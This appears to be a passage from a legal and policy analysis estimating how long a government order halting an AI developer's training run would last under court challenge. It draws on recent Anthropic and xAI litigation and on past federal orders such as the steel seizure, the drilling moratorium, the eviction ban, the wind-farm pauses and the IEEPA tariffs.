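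A well-documented safety order would differ on every one of these points. Suppose the Commerce Department halts a run after three weeks of testing, attaches the results, names the capability that alarms it, explains why it rejected milder steps, and doesn't insult the company. The developer would then have only its statutory and procedural claims. Its due process claim would be weaker too, because a real emergency can justify holding the hearing after the government acts. Lin gave the example of freezing a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. An injunction would also let the developer resume a run that the government calls dangerous.

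### The same dispute in the D.C. Circuit

Hegseth had applied the label under two statutes. Companies must challenge labels applied under one of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, directly in an appeals court. Anthropic asked three appeals judges to suspend the label while they considered the case, and they refused on 8 April, thirteen days after Lin had ruled for Anthropic.

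The judges decided the motion on the balance of hardships alone, without saying that the government was likely to win. They called the legal questions novel and difficult, and agreed that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one business against the prospect of a court telling the military, during a war, which AI supplier to use. They put the case on a fast schedule, with argument on 19 May, but did not decide it until 25 September.

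The court then upheld the label by two votes to one. The statute's wording helped the government because it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, whereas the law in Lin's case refers to an "adversary", as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks can count as manipulation, even without bad intent. It also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. On due process, the majority accepted that the situation was urgent, citing the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises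 that reasoning because the government kept using Claude after applying the label. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the statute for threats such as foreign sabotage.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Full courts seldom agree to rehear a case, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one probably will, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of late November, Anthropic had a permanent injunction against one label, which National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* describes as undisturbed in October. The other label had been in force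 for more than eight months.

The two cases began with the same quarrel, but one label was blocked in about a month and the other may never be. The difference comes partly from the statutes and partly from the judges. The April refusal is the better guide to how long a halt would last, because the judges left a contested government action in place for months without deciding whether it was legal. But a judge may see blocking a halt as a much smaller step. Suspending the label would have forced the military to keep dealing with a supplier it distrusted, while a developer fighting a halt only wants the government to leave its data centre alone.

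### What happens to a developer that sues late

xAI found out in July 2026 that delay can lose a motion by itself. Minnesota had passed a law against "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of real people, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. The law was to take effect on 1 August. xAI asked for a TRO on 29 July, nearly three months after the governor signed the bill, and Judge Donovan Frank refused two days later. Such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate", he wrote, according to CBS News' *Request by Elon Musk's xAI to temporarily halt Minnesota nudification technology ban*.

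He held a hearing on 19 August and refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a case summary, reports that he again relied mainly on the company's lack of diligence. He also found no irreparable harm and thought the balance tipped "steeply" towards the state. He never discussed whether the law violated the First Amendment, which was xAI's whole case. xAI appealed on the day of the ruling.

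A developer under a halt order would rarely wait three months to sue, because a halt takes effect at once. Delay is more likely to hurt a company that negotiates first. Anthropic was still exchanging draft contract terms with the Pentagon on 4 March, five days after the ban, and sued on 9 March. Lin did not hold the wait against it. Six weeks of friendly talks would be harder to explain, especially if the company had meanwhile told investors that the halt was manageable. Officials who want to prolong a halt therefore have a reason to keep the talks going, and the developer's lawyers have a reason to file early even if they hope to settle.

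### What slows relief

Export orders are unusually hard to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most functions under it from the APA, including the APA's provisions on judicial review. A company facing an order like the one Commerce sent Anthropic in June could not use the APA to argue that the department had ignored evidence, given a contrived reason or made an ordinary error in reading the statute. It would have to bring a constitutional claim or an ultra vires claim. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared an ultra vires claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. Even Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on almost everything else, rejected the company's ultra vires claim against the president's directive.

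So an export order may survive longer than its legal weaknesses suggest. A judge could agree that typing a question into a model is not an export but still decide that Commerce's contrary reading isn't wrong enough to exceed its powers. Sanctions orders under IEEPA have no such general protection, and companies regularly challenge the Treasury's sanctions decisions under the APA. An official who cares only about delay would prefer the export statute, although it covers foreigners' access to a model more easily than it covers training.

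Classified evidence also takes time. IEEPA expressly allows the government to submit it to the judge privately, but the company's lawyers will object that they can't answer evidence they haven't seen. The two sides may then spend days or weeks arguing over unclassified summaries or waiting for security clearances. The D.C. Circuit held in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that a company the government had ordered to sell its wind farms near a naval site was entitled to see at least the unclassified evidence. Anthropic's case in San Francisco involved almost none of this, because the government filed everything publicly except one vendor's proprietary report. But a test of whether a model can take down a power grid would almost certainly produce classified results.

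Judges also defer to the executive on national security, to varying degrees. At the May argument in the D.C. Circuit, two of the three judges questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth's decision at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin accepted that she owed the government deference, but wanted it to provide some evidence.

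### When a court frees one developer and not its rivals

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a dispute over birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to block a government policy for everybody. An injunction should go no further than giving complete relief to the parties who sued. If Legion LegalTech, the San Jose software company that challenged the June order as a customer, had won such an injunction, Anthropic might have had to restore Fable 5 only for that company.

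Companies can still seek wider relief by suing together or as a class, and the Court did not decide whether the APA lets a judge set aside an agency's action for everyone. But if a developer can't use the APA, because the order rests on the export statute or comes from the president personally, any relief it wins will probably cover only itself.

This matters a lot for an order to the whole industry, but not for an order halting one company's run, since the company that sues is then the only target. Suppose five developers stop on the same day, and one wins a TRO on day 8. The other four must stay idle until they win their own orders, perhaps on day 15. They can cite the first ruling, which other trial judges may follow but don't have to. They also have a stronger claim of irreparable harm than they had a week earlier, because a competitor is now pulling ahead.

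The safety benefit depends on how soon the companies closest to a dangerous capability can resume work, not on the average length of the halts. If all five companies were equally close, the first to resume would reach the capability first, and the order would have delayed it by eight days. The others' extra week of delay would add little, unless the danger grows with the number of companies that have such a model. If the first company to resume was two months behind the leader, its early return to work would matter much less. Unfortunately, the first company to sue is likely to be the one least persuaded that the danger is real, and so perhaps the one that officials most wanted to stop.

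The government would then be enforcing the order only against the companies that obeyed it and did not sue, while the company that sued could keep training. Officials could ask an appeals court to reinstate the halt for everyone, which the next section covers. Otherwise, they would be under great pressure to lift the order for all five companies.

### How the evidence affects the length of a halt

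The strength of the government's evidence affects almost every stage of the case. Strong evidence makes the judge less willing to grant a temporary restraining order on a few hours' notice, excuses the lack of a prior hearing, and gives the judge something to weigh against the company's losses. An order without supporting evidence might end within a week.

Invented but plausible numbers show how much the strength of the evidence could matter. If an order with thin evidence has a 60 per cent chance of being blocked by a TRO after 7 days, and is otherwise blocked by an injunction after 34 days, as in Anthropic's case in San Francisco, it would be in force for about 18 days on average (0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 34). A well-documented order might have a 10 per cent chance of ending after 7 days, a 40 per cent chance of ending after 34, and a 50 per cent chance of lasting until a final ruling after 200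 days, which is how long the D.C. Circuit took. It would be in force for about 114 days on average, mostly because of the 50 per cent of cases in which the judge refuses emergency relief.

If the statute plainly doesn't cover AI training, many judges will say so quickly, however frightening the test results are. Lin quoted an earlier ruling that the government "cannot suffer harm from an injunction that merely ends an unlawful practice". Strong evidence helps the government most when the legal question is close enough that a judge can put off answering it.

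Officials with weak cases will get the least delay from the courts, even though they have little else to justify their orders. An official who can't persuade a judge to wait even two weeks should ask whether her confidence in the danger is justified. It may still be justified if, for example, her evidence is too technical to explain at a hurried hearing or too secret to show to the company.

Courts judge an order mostly on the record that officials had assembled when they signed it. The Pentagon wrote its justification for the label days after Hegseth announced it, and Lin treated the timing as a sign that the reasons were invented. Officials who expect a lawsuit would do better to finish the tests and write down why milder measures won't work before they send the order. But that preparation takes days, and the training run continues in the meantime.

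## How long past orders lasted once challenged

An injunction may free a developer for only a few hours, because the government can ask the courts to suspend the ruling while it appeals, or withdraw the blocked order and issue another. Five well-known federal orders that lost in court were in force for periods ranging from 23 days to more than a year, depending mostly on whether a higher court allowed them to continue during the appeal.

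### How the government keeps a blocked order alive

Government lawyers normally have to start by asking the judge who ruled against them to suspend the ruling, and this sometimes works. In May 2021 a federal judge in Washington held that a national ban on evictions was illegal, and nine days later she agreed to leave it in force during the appeal.

If the judge refuses, the lawyers go to the appeals court and usually also ask for an administrative stay, which keeps things as they are for the moment regardless of who is likely to win. In an AI case, both sides could claim to be defending the status quo, the government because the run has stopped and the developer because its normal business is to train models. An administrative stay has no fixed time limit, but in a 2024 immigration case Justice Amy Coney Barrett warned that one should last no longer than the court needs to make an intelligent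 decision about a longer stay.

Suppose a judge blocks a halt on day 8, the appeals court grants an administrative stay on day 9, and two weeks later it refuses a longer stay. The halt ends on day 23, although the government has lost every ruling on the law.

*Nken v. Holder* (Roberts, 2009), a deportation case, sets the test for the longer stay. Chief Justice Roberts explained that an appeal can take so long that the decision comes too late for the party that asked for it. In deciding whether to grant a stay, a court asks whether the government has made a strong showing that it is likely to win the appeal, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay will substantially injure the other parties, and where the public interest lies. The trial judge has just answered nearly the same questions under *Winter*, except that the government, rather than the developer, now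 has to persuade the court.

Irreparable harm is probably the government's best argument in an AI case. If the training run will finish before the appeal does, winning the appeal would be worthless without a stay. The developer can answer equally well that a halt lasting through the appeal gives the government everything it wanted even if it loses.

The government can also apply to the Supreme Court, which has granted most of its emergency applications since January 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* counted 27 emergency orders in cases related to the administration over the following year, of which 21 (78 per cent) favoured the president. Ballotpedia's *U.S. Supreme Court has granted 83% of the Trump administration’s requests* (2025) found that the Court had fully granted 19 of the 23 applications it had decided by 1 October 2025. The Brennan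 Center's *Supreme Court Abuse of the Shadow Docket Under Trump* (2026), a critical analysis, puts the administration's success rate at 80 per cent. The Court grants emergency applications more often than it did under Biden or in Trump's first term. According to SCOTUSblog, a news site that covers the Court, the justices granted 31 per cent of substantive emergency applications during Biden's presidency and 46 per cent during Trump's first term, against 67 per cent so far in his second.

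These figures don't mean that a halt order would have an 80 per cent chance of being revived. The solicitor general, who represents the government before the Court, chooses which cases to bring and presumably picks those he expects to win. Many of the cases concerned immigration, federal employees or grants, and few involved an order telling an American company to stop its business. It is also hard to know which arguments worked, because the Court rarely gives its reasons in these cases, a practice that The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, criticises.

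The Bloomberg count also excludes requests on which the justices put off a decision, and delay hurts the government if its order is already blocked. In the autumn of 2025, the Court took about two months to refuse the president's request to deploy the National Guard in Illinois, and the deployment stayed blocked throughout. If a three-week halt were blocked and the Court took as long to decide, the developer could finish its run before the justices ruled.

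Officials can also replace the blocked order. An injunction covers only what its text forbids, so a new order with better reasons may fall outside it. This works when the judge objected to how an agency reached or explained its decision. If she found that the statute doesn't allow the order at all, officials need a different statute.

### The steel mills in 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a national strike for 12:01 am on 9 April. A few hours before it was due to start, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government. The companies obeyed under protest and sued, as *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (Black, 1952) recounts.

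The government argued that Truman had inherent power as president to avert a national catastrophe. It did not rely on either of the two laws that allowed it to seize property. It admitted that it hadn't met their conditions, and it described the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

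A judge refused the companies' first request, for a restraining order, according to ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952*. On 30 April, 22 days after the seizure, another judge granted an injunction, but the appeals court suspended it the same day. On 3 May the Supreme Court took the case before the appeals court had decided it, and kept the injunction suspended on condition that Sawyer change no terms of employment, according to its order in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. Et Al. v. Sawyer* (1952). Two justices voted against taking the case at that point. If they had prevailed, the seizure would probably have lasted longer. The Court heard argument on 12 and 13 May and ruled against Truman on 2 June.

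The seizure was therefore in force for 55 days, and 33 of those came after a judge had blocked it. It only postponed the strike, as the union walked out after the Supreme Court's ruling and stayed out for more than seven weeks. The union had also struck for a few days when it heard about the injunction, even though the appeals court acted almost at once. The condition on the stay may have made a settlement harder to reach, since Sawyer could no longer pressure the companies by threatening to raise wages himself.

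The case is an imperfect precedent for an AI halt because Truman wanted to keep production going. His order left the mills' managers in place and let the companies keep paying dividends. A court can much more easily grant a stay that leaves a factory working than one that leaves a data centre idle. However, the Court rejected an argument that the government might make again, that a company suffers no irreparable harm if it can claim compensation later. The majority doubted that the steel companies could recover anything for an unlawful seizure, and thought their losses would be hard to measure.

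Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer, the 1952 steel seizure case, is most useful as evidence of how quickly the Supreme Court can settle a question when it wants to. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which warned about emergency power, has since become more influential than the majority's.

### Deepwater drilling in 2010

The Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers and starting a spill that lasted almost three months. On 28 May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months, which stopped work on 33 wells. *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (Southwick, 2013), a decision of the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, gives the dates of what followed.

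Hornbeck, whose ships served most of the 33 wells, sued with about 40 other firms on 7 June and won an injunction on 22 June, the 25th day. The trial judge found that the department had probably failed to explain its decision properly. The department had claimed in its safety report that seven experts had reviewed the recommendations, but five of them had never reviewed or agreed to a six-month moratorium.

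Salazar announced the same day that he would issue a new order. He repeated this to a Senate subcommittee the next day, and the following week one of his assistant secretaries told an industry meeting that a second moratorium was coming. A drilling company's lawyer who attended took this as a signal not to spend money on restarting. On 8 July the Fifth Circuit refused Salazar's request for a stay, but said he could ask again if he could show that the rigs had begun drilling or were about to.

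On 12 July Salazar withdrew the May order and issued another with the same scope and a much fuller explanation. The department cited 618 new documents, totalling over 6,000 pages. The trial judge was sceptical, since nearly every statement in the new order could have come from material available in May. But Hornbeck had sued over the May order, and on 29 September the Fifth Circuit dismissed the appeal as moot because that order no longer had effect. Salazar lifted the second moratorium on 12 October, a few weeks early, and the courts never decided in Hornbeck's case whether it was lawful.

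The government's two orders kept a moratorium on deepwater drilling in force for 117 of the 137 days between 28 May and 12 October. The 20-day gap between them was of little use to the companies, because restarting a rig is expensive and they had good reason to expect another order before they could recover the cost. An AI developer would probably use such a gap to resume training. It could restart from a saved copy of the model within hours or days, and the prospect of a new order would give it a reason to hurry.

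Hornbeck then asked the trial judge to hold the department in contempt. He found it in civil contempt, citing its "determined disregard" of the injunction, and awarded the companies about $530,000 in fees and costs. The Fifth Circuit reversed that ruling two to one in November 2012 and reached the same result in a revised opinion the following April. Judge Leslie Southwick agreed that the department had immediately tried to avoid the injunction's effect. But the injunction only prohibited the department from enforcing the May order, on the stated ground that the department had failed to explain it. It did not forbid a new moratorium, even an identical one. Judge Jennifer Elrod dissented, warning that the majority's decision might encourage litigants to find creative ways around court orders.

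The decision is narrow, though officials planning a halt might find it encouraging. Southwick wrote that if the judge had enjoined the moratorium because it exceeded the department's authority, "this would be a very different case". He also noted that contempt would have had a stronger basis if the injunction had been broader and expressly forbidden the end-run. A developer's lawyers can now ask for such an injunction. Most of the objections to an AI halt concern authority. A second order could fix a missing explanation or a missed consultation, but if officials lacked authority, they would have to start again under another statute. A judge who had just read their first set of reasons might then suspect that their aim was delay.

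The drilling case does resemble a safety halt in other ways. A disaster had already happened, the danger of another was real, and the Interior Department could say what it would use the time for. It issued new rules on well design and workplace safety at the end of September, and those rules outlasted the moratorium. Interior also controlled the permits, and it did not approve the first new deepwater well of the suspended kind until late February 2011, more than four months after it lifted the ban. No federal agency issues permits for AI training, so a training halt would end when the order did. Export restrictions could last longer, because the Commerce Department could withdraw a ban and still be slow to approve licences.

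### The eviction ban in August 2021

Of these cases, President Biden's second eviction ban most closely fits the argument that a legally doubtful order can buy time, because he made that argument himself.

From September 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) banned most evictions to slow the spread of Covid-19. It relied on a 1944 statute that lets health officials take measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. A judge held on 5 May 2021 that the statute did not allow the ban, but she stayed her ruling, so the ban remained in force. She doubted that the government was likely to win its appeal, but granted the stay because the government had raised a serious legal question and the other factors favoured a stay. On 29 June the Supreme Court declined, by five votes to four, to lift the stay.

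Justice Brett Kavanaugh cast the deciding vote to leave the CDC's eviction ban in force even though he thought it illegal. He explained in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* that the CDC planned to end the ban in a few weeks, and that this time would allow a more orderly distribution of the rental aid Congress had already approved. His vote suggests that a judge may leave an order, such as a short halt to AI development, in force despite thinking it unlawful, if it has a firm end date and officials can name the work they will finish before then.

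The eviction ban expired on 31 July 2021. On 2 August the White House announced in *Statement by Press Secretary Jen Psaki on Eviction Prevention Efforts* (Psaki, 2021) that the CDC's director and her team had been "unable to find legal authority" for a new one. *Biden White House, under pressure from Democrats, responds on evictions* (Good Morning America) reported that one of Biden's advisers said the president was pressing the matter "even when legal authority looks slim". On 3 August the CDC issued a new ban, which covered counties with substantial or high COVID-19 transmission and was due to run until 3 October. Biden told reporters that most constitutional scholars expected such a ban to fail, but that at a minimum, litigation would probably give some additional time to get rental aid to people behind on their rent.

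Landlords returned to court on 4 August, according to the Structured Finance Association, a trade group. The trial judge now thought the government would probably lose, and that the harm to landlords had grown while the need for the ban had shrunk. But she believed she couldn't lift her stay, because the appeals court had refused to do so in June. So the stay she had granted for the old ban protected the new one from its first day. The D.C. Circuit (2021) refused to lift it on 20 August, in a one-paragraph order. The Supreme Court's (2021) docket shows that the landlords applied there the same day and won on 26 August.

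The new eviction ban lasted 23 days. The Supreme Court was less patient with this second attempt and ruled within six days of the application. The majority in *Alabama Assn. of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Servs* (2021) found it "difficult to imagine" the landlords losing. It noted that the government had already had three more months to hand out rental aid, and cited the steel case to show that even a belief in imminent catastrophe can't replace authority from Congress. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with two others, replied that the new ban was narrower, that lower courts disagreed about the statute, and that Covid cases had reached 150,000 a day.

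The 23 days may have done some good, because state and local governments were paying out rental aid while the ban was in force. Lawder (2021), in *State, local govts disburse $2.3 billion in Aug. rental aid*, reported that they paid out over $2.3 billion in August, up from $1.7 billion in July, and helped 420,600 households. The Treasury later revised the August total to about $2.6 billion. If the governments spent the money evenly through the month, they paid out between $1.7 billion and $1.9 billion during the ban.

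The ban didn't cause those payments, though. Congress had approved $46.5 billion before August, and the local programmes were already speeding up. *August Treasury Data on ERA1 and ERA2 Show Spending Uptick* (2021), from the housing advocacy group NLIHC, describes a substantial acceleration in August. The programmes paid out even more in September, after the ban had ended. The Treasury Department's *More than 510,000 Households Received Emergency Rental Assistance in September* gives a total of nearly $2.8 billion for that month. The ban could, however, keep tenants in their homes until the money reached them. Measuring that benefit would require knowing how many of them would otherwise have lost their homes in those 23 days, which can't be worked out from the payment figures.

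The National Association of Counties' *State and local governments distributed $2.8 billion in emergency rental assistance* reports no rise in eviction filings in September and credits quick local action. This is ambiguous evidence about the eviction ban. The extra weeks may have let enough aid through to prevent a wave of evictions, or the aid, together with local bans and court programmes, might have prevented it anyway. Meanwhile, landlords went without rent, and some later claimed compensation from the government.

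The CDC's eviction ban is a good comparison for the reasoning behind an AI halt order, but it had a very different target. The ban applied to millions of landlords, who mostly needed a court's help to evict anyone. A halt order would apply to a few rich companies that could sue the next day, and no existing stay would protect the order. The government also had a use for the time, because by August 2021 it had the money, offices and application forms and needed only more days to process claims. An AI halt would be comparable if, for instance, engineers had already written a software patch and hospitals and power companies needed two weeks to install it.

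### The wind farms in 2025 and 2026

On 22 August 2025, the Interior Department ordered work to stop on Revolution Wind, a wind farm off Rhode Island and Connecticut that was 80 per cent complete. The department cited unspecified national security concerns. The owners, Ørsted and Skyborn Renewables, sued and asked for an injunction on 4 September, according to Global Construction Review's *US judge halts Trump's attack on Revolution Wind*. Judge Royce Lamberth granted it on 22 September, 31 days after the order and 18 days after the suit, allowing work to resume immediately.

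The stoppage was costing the project up to $2.3 million a day (CT Mirror, 2025), or up to about $71 million over 31 days. According to S&P Global, Ørsted told investors that the extra spending on its half share was up to $15 million a week, with another $10 million a week from knock-on delays to a second wind farm, Sunrise Wind.

In a two-page written opinion, Lamberth found for the developers on every factor of the *Winter* test, Saving Seafood (2025) reported. At the hearing he said there was "no question in my mind of irreparable harm". He considered the daily cost, the owners' reliance on their federal approval, and the consequences of missing construction deadlines.

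On 22 December the department tried again, this time citing classified military reports. It paused all five fully permitted offshore wind farms then under construction, including Revolution Wind, for 90 days. In mid-January Lamberth blocked the new pause for Revolution Wind. He said the administration had made little effort to explain its "unreasonable and seemingly unjustified change in position", according to The Bond Buyer's *A court overrules Trump’s halt on Connecticut wind farm again*.

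Of the five paused projects, Sunrise Wind waited longest for relief, winning its injunction on 2 February, 42 days into the pause. JURIST's *US judge allows wind-power project off New York coast to progress* (2026) reports that the project was 45 per cent complete and had cost $7 billion, and that Ørsted said it had lost $2.5 million a day since 22 December. That comes to about $105 million over the 42 days. By 2 February all five projects had won emergency relief, according to *Courts Blow Back the Trump Administration’s Offshore Wind Freeze* by NRDC, an environmental group that supports them.

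Revolution Wind was therefore idle for about 52 days under two orders. The wider pause gave the government another three to six weeks per project, but only because each owner had to win its own injunction. The delays do not seem to have produced anything lasting. After the September ruling, the department said it would keep investigating possible security concerns while work resumed, so the investigation does not seem to have required a stoppage.

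Of the five cases, the wind farm case looks most like an order to halt a single training run. The government stopped a private company's expensive, half-finished project, cited security, and gave a judge very little to weigh against losses of millions a day. An AI developer might find it slightly harder to get an order blocked. The wind farms' owners had spent billions in reliance on federal permits, and they needed specialised ships that might not be available later, whereas a developer can put idle chips to other work. Even so, a government that stops a frontier run and won't explain why should expect the halt to last about a month, and perhaps less if the developer sues faster than Ørsted did.

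### The emergency tariffs in 2025 and 2026

President Trump's emergency tariffs lasted far longer. He imposed them under IEEPA, the sanctions statute, citing drug trafficking and the trade deficit, and the first took effect on 4 February 2025. The tariffs eventually included a 10 per cent baseline on imports from all trading partners and rates of up to 145 per cent on some Chinese goods, according to the American Society of International Law.

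The Court of International Trade, which handles customs disputes, ruled against the tariffs on 28 May 2025. The next day, the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from that court, granted an administrative stay. In June it replaced that with a stay pending appeal, and in August the full court agreed that the tariffs were unlawful but left them in place so that the government could appeal to the Supreme Court. Another group of importers, led by the toy company Learning Resources, had petitioned the Supreme Court earlier. On 20 June the justices refused to speed up that petition, and on 9 September they agreed to hear the dispute, according to the docket on SCOTUSblog.

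The Supreme Court heard argument on 5 November 2025 and ruled by six votes to three on 20 February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, according to SCOTUSblog's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. By then the government had collected the tariffs for 381 days, 268 of them after the trade court's ruling. It lost in every court that decided whether the general tariffs were lawful, but stays let it keep collecting them until the Supreme Court ruled.

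On the day the court ruled against his tariffs, Trump announced a 10 per cent global tariff under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. That statute allows tariffs of up to 15 per cent to deal with balance-of-payments problems, but only for 150 days unless Congress extends them. He could therefore replace part of what he had lost by using a narrower power that Congress had granted. An official whose AI halt fails under one statute could look for a similar substitute, but Congress has not granted a temporary power over AI training that would work.

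The Court gave no guidance on whether or how the government should refund the more than $200 billion it had collected, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Media Roundup*. Importers had to pursue refunds through the trade court and the customs service. By then, some of the harm was permanent, since a refund doesn't revive a small importer that has closed or repay a shopper who paid a higher price.

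Refunds probably help to explain why the tariffs survived so long. Government lawyers assured the courts that the importers who had sued would get their money back if they won, which made the harm look repairable. They also warned that an injunction would disrupt trade negotiations. A refund can't restore the time a halted AI developer loses, so an appeals court should find a stay harder to justify in an AI case. But the government could also claim that blocking the order would do more serious harm than disrupting trade negotiations.

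The Supreme Court's ruling may be less damaging to an AI order under IEEPA than it first appears. The six justices in the majority agreed that the power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them, but only three relied on the major questions doctrine. IEEPA expressly allows a president to prevent or prohibit certain transactions involving foreign interests, and a halt order would at least be a prohibition. But if the order halted purely domestic training, the government would struggle to show the foreign threat that the statute requires.

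### Comparing the five cases

These cases are not a random sample, so they can't give a success rate or a meaningful average. They are famous partly because the government lost, and they are well documented because somebody sued. A fair sample would also include orders that companies obeyed without going to court, as Anthropic did in June 2026, and orders that the courts upheld, such as the Pentagon label that survived in the D.C. Circuit. Those would probably raise the typical duration. A fair sample would also include obscure orders that agencies dropped as soon as a lawyer complained, which would lower it.

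The wind farm and tariff orders both rested on weak legal grounds, but the wind farm orders lasted about a month at a time and the tariffs lasted more than a year. The wind developers showed a judge immediate losses that they could not recover, and no appeals court intervened. The importers lost money that the government promised to repay, and three courts let it keep collecting. A halted AI developer's losses would be more like those of the wind developers. But if the government has strong evidence of danger, it would have a far better case for a stay than it had with the wind farms. A stay could extend the halt by anywhere from 33 days, as in the steel case, to nine months, as with the tariffs.

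An official who plans on a stay can't reliably judge in advance whether she will get one. She doesn't know which judges will hear the appeal, and the Supreme Court's recent willingness to grant stays may not extend to a dispute of this kind. It would be safer to plan for the order to end with the first injunction and to treat any time a stay adds as extra.

The table counts days from each order's start. For the tariffs, the start is the date the first one took effect.

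| Order | Days until a court blocked it or held it unlawful | Days in force | What outlasted the defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, 1952 | 22 | 55 | No settlement; the strike went ahead |
| Drilling moratorium, 2010 | 25 | 117, under two orders | New drilling safety rules |
| Eviction ban, August 2021 | 23 | 23 | Perhaps $1.7–1.9 billion in rental aid, much of which tenants would have received anyway |
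| Revolution Wind stop-work order, August 2025 | 31 | 31 | Nothing apparent |
| Pause of five wind farms, December 2025 | About 21 for Revolution Wind, 42 for Sunrise Wind | The same | Nothing apparent |
| IEEPA tariffs, 2025–26 | 113 | 381 | A temporary replacement tariff; over $200 billion collected, subject to refund claims |

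## Estimating the days gained and what they are worth

A halt order that is in force for 28 days rarely delays a model by exactly 28 days. The developer may keep some of the work going, it needs time to restart, and its staff can then hurry to recover what they lost. The net delay, or days gained, is roughly:

*days gained = (expected days in force × share of work actually stopped + restart time) × (1 − share recovered by catch-up)*

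"Work" here means progress towards whatever officials fear. A company has stopped this work completely if it moves its idle chips to serving customers, but not if it uses them to test ideas for the next stage of training.

### A worked example

Suppose an official thinks her order has a 35 per cent chance of lasting 7 days before a temporary restraining order blocks it, a 45 per cent chance of lasting 28 days before an injunction does, and a 20 per cent chance of lasting 180 days because a stay keeps it in force during an appeal. These figures are illustrative. The mean duration is about 51 days (0.35 × 7 + 0.45 × 28 + 0.20 × 180) and the median is 28.

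She also assumes that 80 per cent of the relevant work stops, that restarting takes 5 days, and that the developer later recovers 30 per cent of the delay. She therefore gains (51 × 0.8 + 5) × 0.7, or about 32 days, on average, and about 19 days in the median case.

| Days in force | Chance | Days gained |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35% | 7 |
| 28 | 45% | 19 |
| 180 | 20% | 104 |
| Mean: 51 | | 32 |

The 180-day case happens only one time in five, but it accounts for 36 of the 51 days in the mean time in force, or about 70 per cent. An official who issues a single order has an 80 per cent chance of gaining 19 days or fewer, and none of the three outcomes is close to the mean gain of 32 days. The mean is suitable for a government that expects to issue many such orders, or for work in which every extra day is worth the same. Otherwise, the official should plan around the median.

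The number of days gained depends heavily on the strength of the evidence behind the order. Under the same assumptions about compliance, restarting and catch-up, an order with thin evidence would gain about 13 days, based on the earlier invented average of 18 days in force. A well-documented order would gain about 68 days, based on the invented average of 114.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

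| Change to the example | Mean days gained | Days gained in the median case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 19 |
| Only half the work stops | 21 | 13 |
| All the work stops | 39 | 23 |
| Restarting takes 15 days | 39 | 26 |
| The developer recovers 60% of the delay | 18 | 11 |
| The developer recovers nothing | 46 | 27 |
| The 180-day case has a 10% chance and the 28-day case 55% | 24 | 19 |
| The longest case lasts 365 days | 53 | 19 |

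The mean depends heavily on how likely a long stay is and how long it would last, which an official is least able to predict. Neither affects the median case. She has more influence over compliance, because she can write an order that is hard to interpret narrowly and ask for access to the company's computing records.

Catch-up matters a lot in every case, and nobody has measured it after a forced halt. There is good reason to expect the developer to try hard, because each week of delay uses up part of a short earning period. According to an explanation carried on a software developer's blog while Fable 5 was offline in June (Willison, 2026), an AI developer recovers a significant fraction of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors match the model and margins shrink. A single percentage for catch-up is also crude, because the share recovered probably depends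 on the length of the halt. A team might recover most of a lost week by working weekends and borrowing chips from other projects, but it could hardly recover half of a lost six months that way.

How the developer catches up matters too. If it recovers ten days, officials lose ten days of delay, whether it adds chips or cuts ten days from its safety tests. But if it cuts the tests, the model is also less well tested, so the order could leave the public worse off than no order, even though the model arrives later.

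### Work that needs a fixed number of days

Some work does good in proportion to the time available. Every extra day of the August 2021 eviction ban gave local offices another day to pay out rental aid, so the expected number of days was a fair measure of what the ban could achieve. Other work achieves little until it is complete. If utilities need 21 days to test and install a software patch, a 15-day halt leaves them exposed, and a 180-day halt protects them no better than a 21-day halt.

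For work of that kind, an official needs the chance that the order lasts long enough. On the illustrative figures, a 21-day task fits within the order 65 per cent of the time and a 90-day task 20 per cent of the time. The mean would mislead her badly here. An average of 51 days suggests that a 45-day task would fit, but only the 180-day case is long enough for it. (A real order could also last 15 days or 60, so the chance would fall more gradually than it does with three fixed lengths.)

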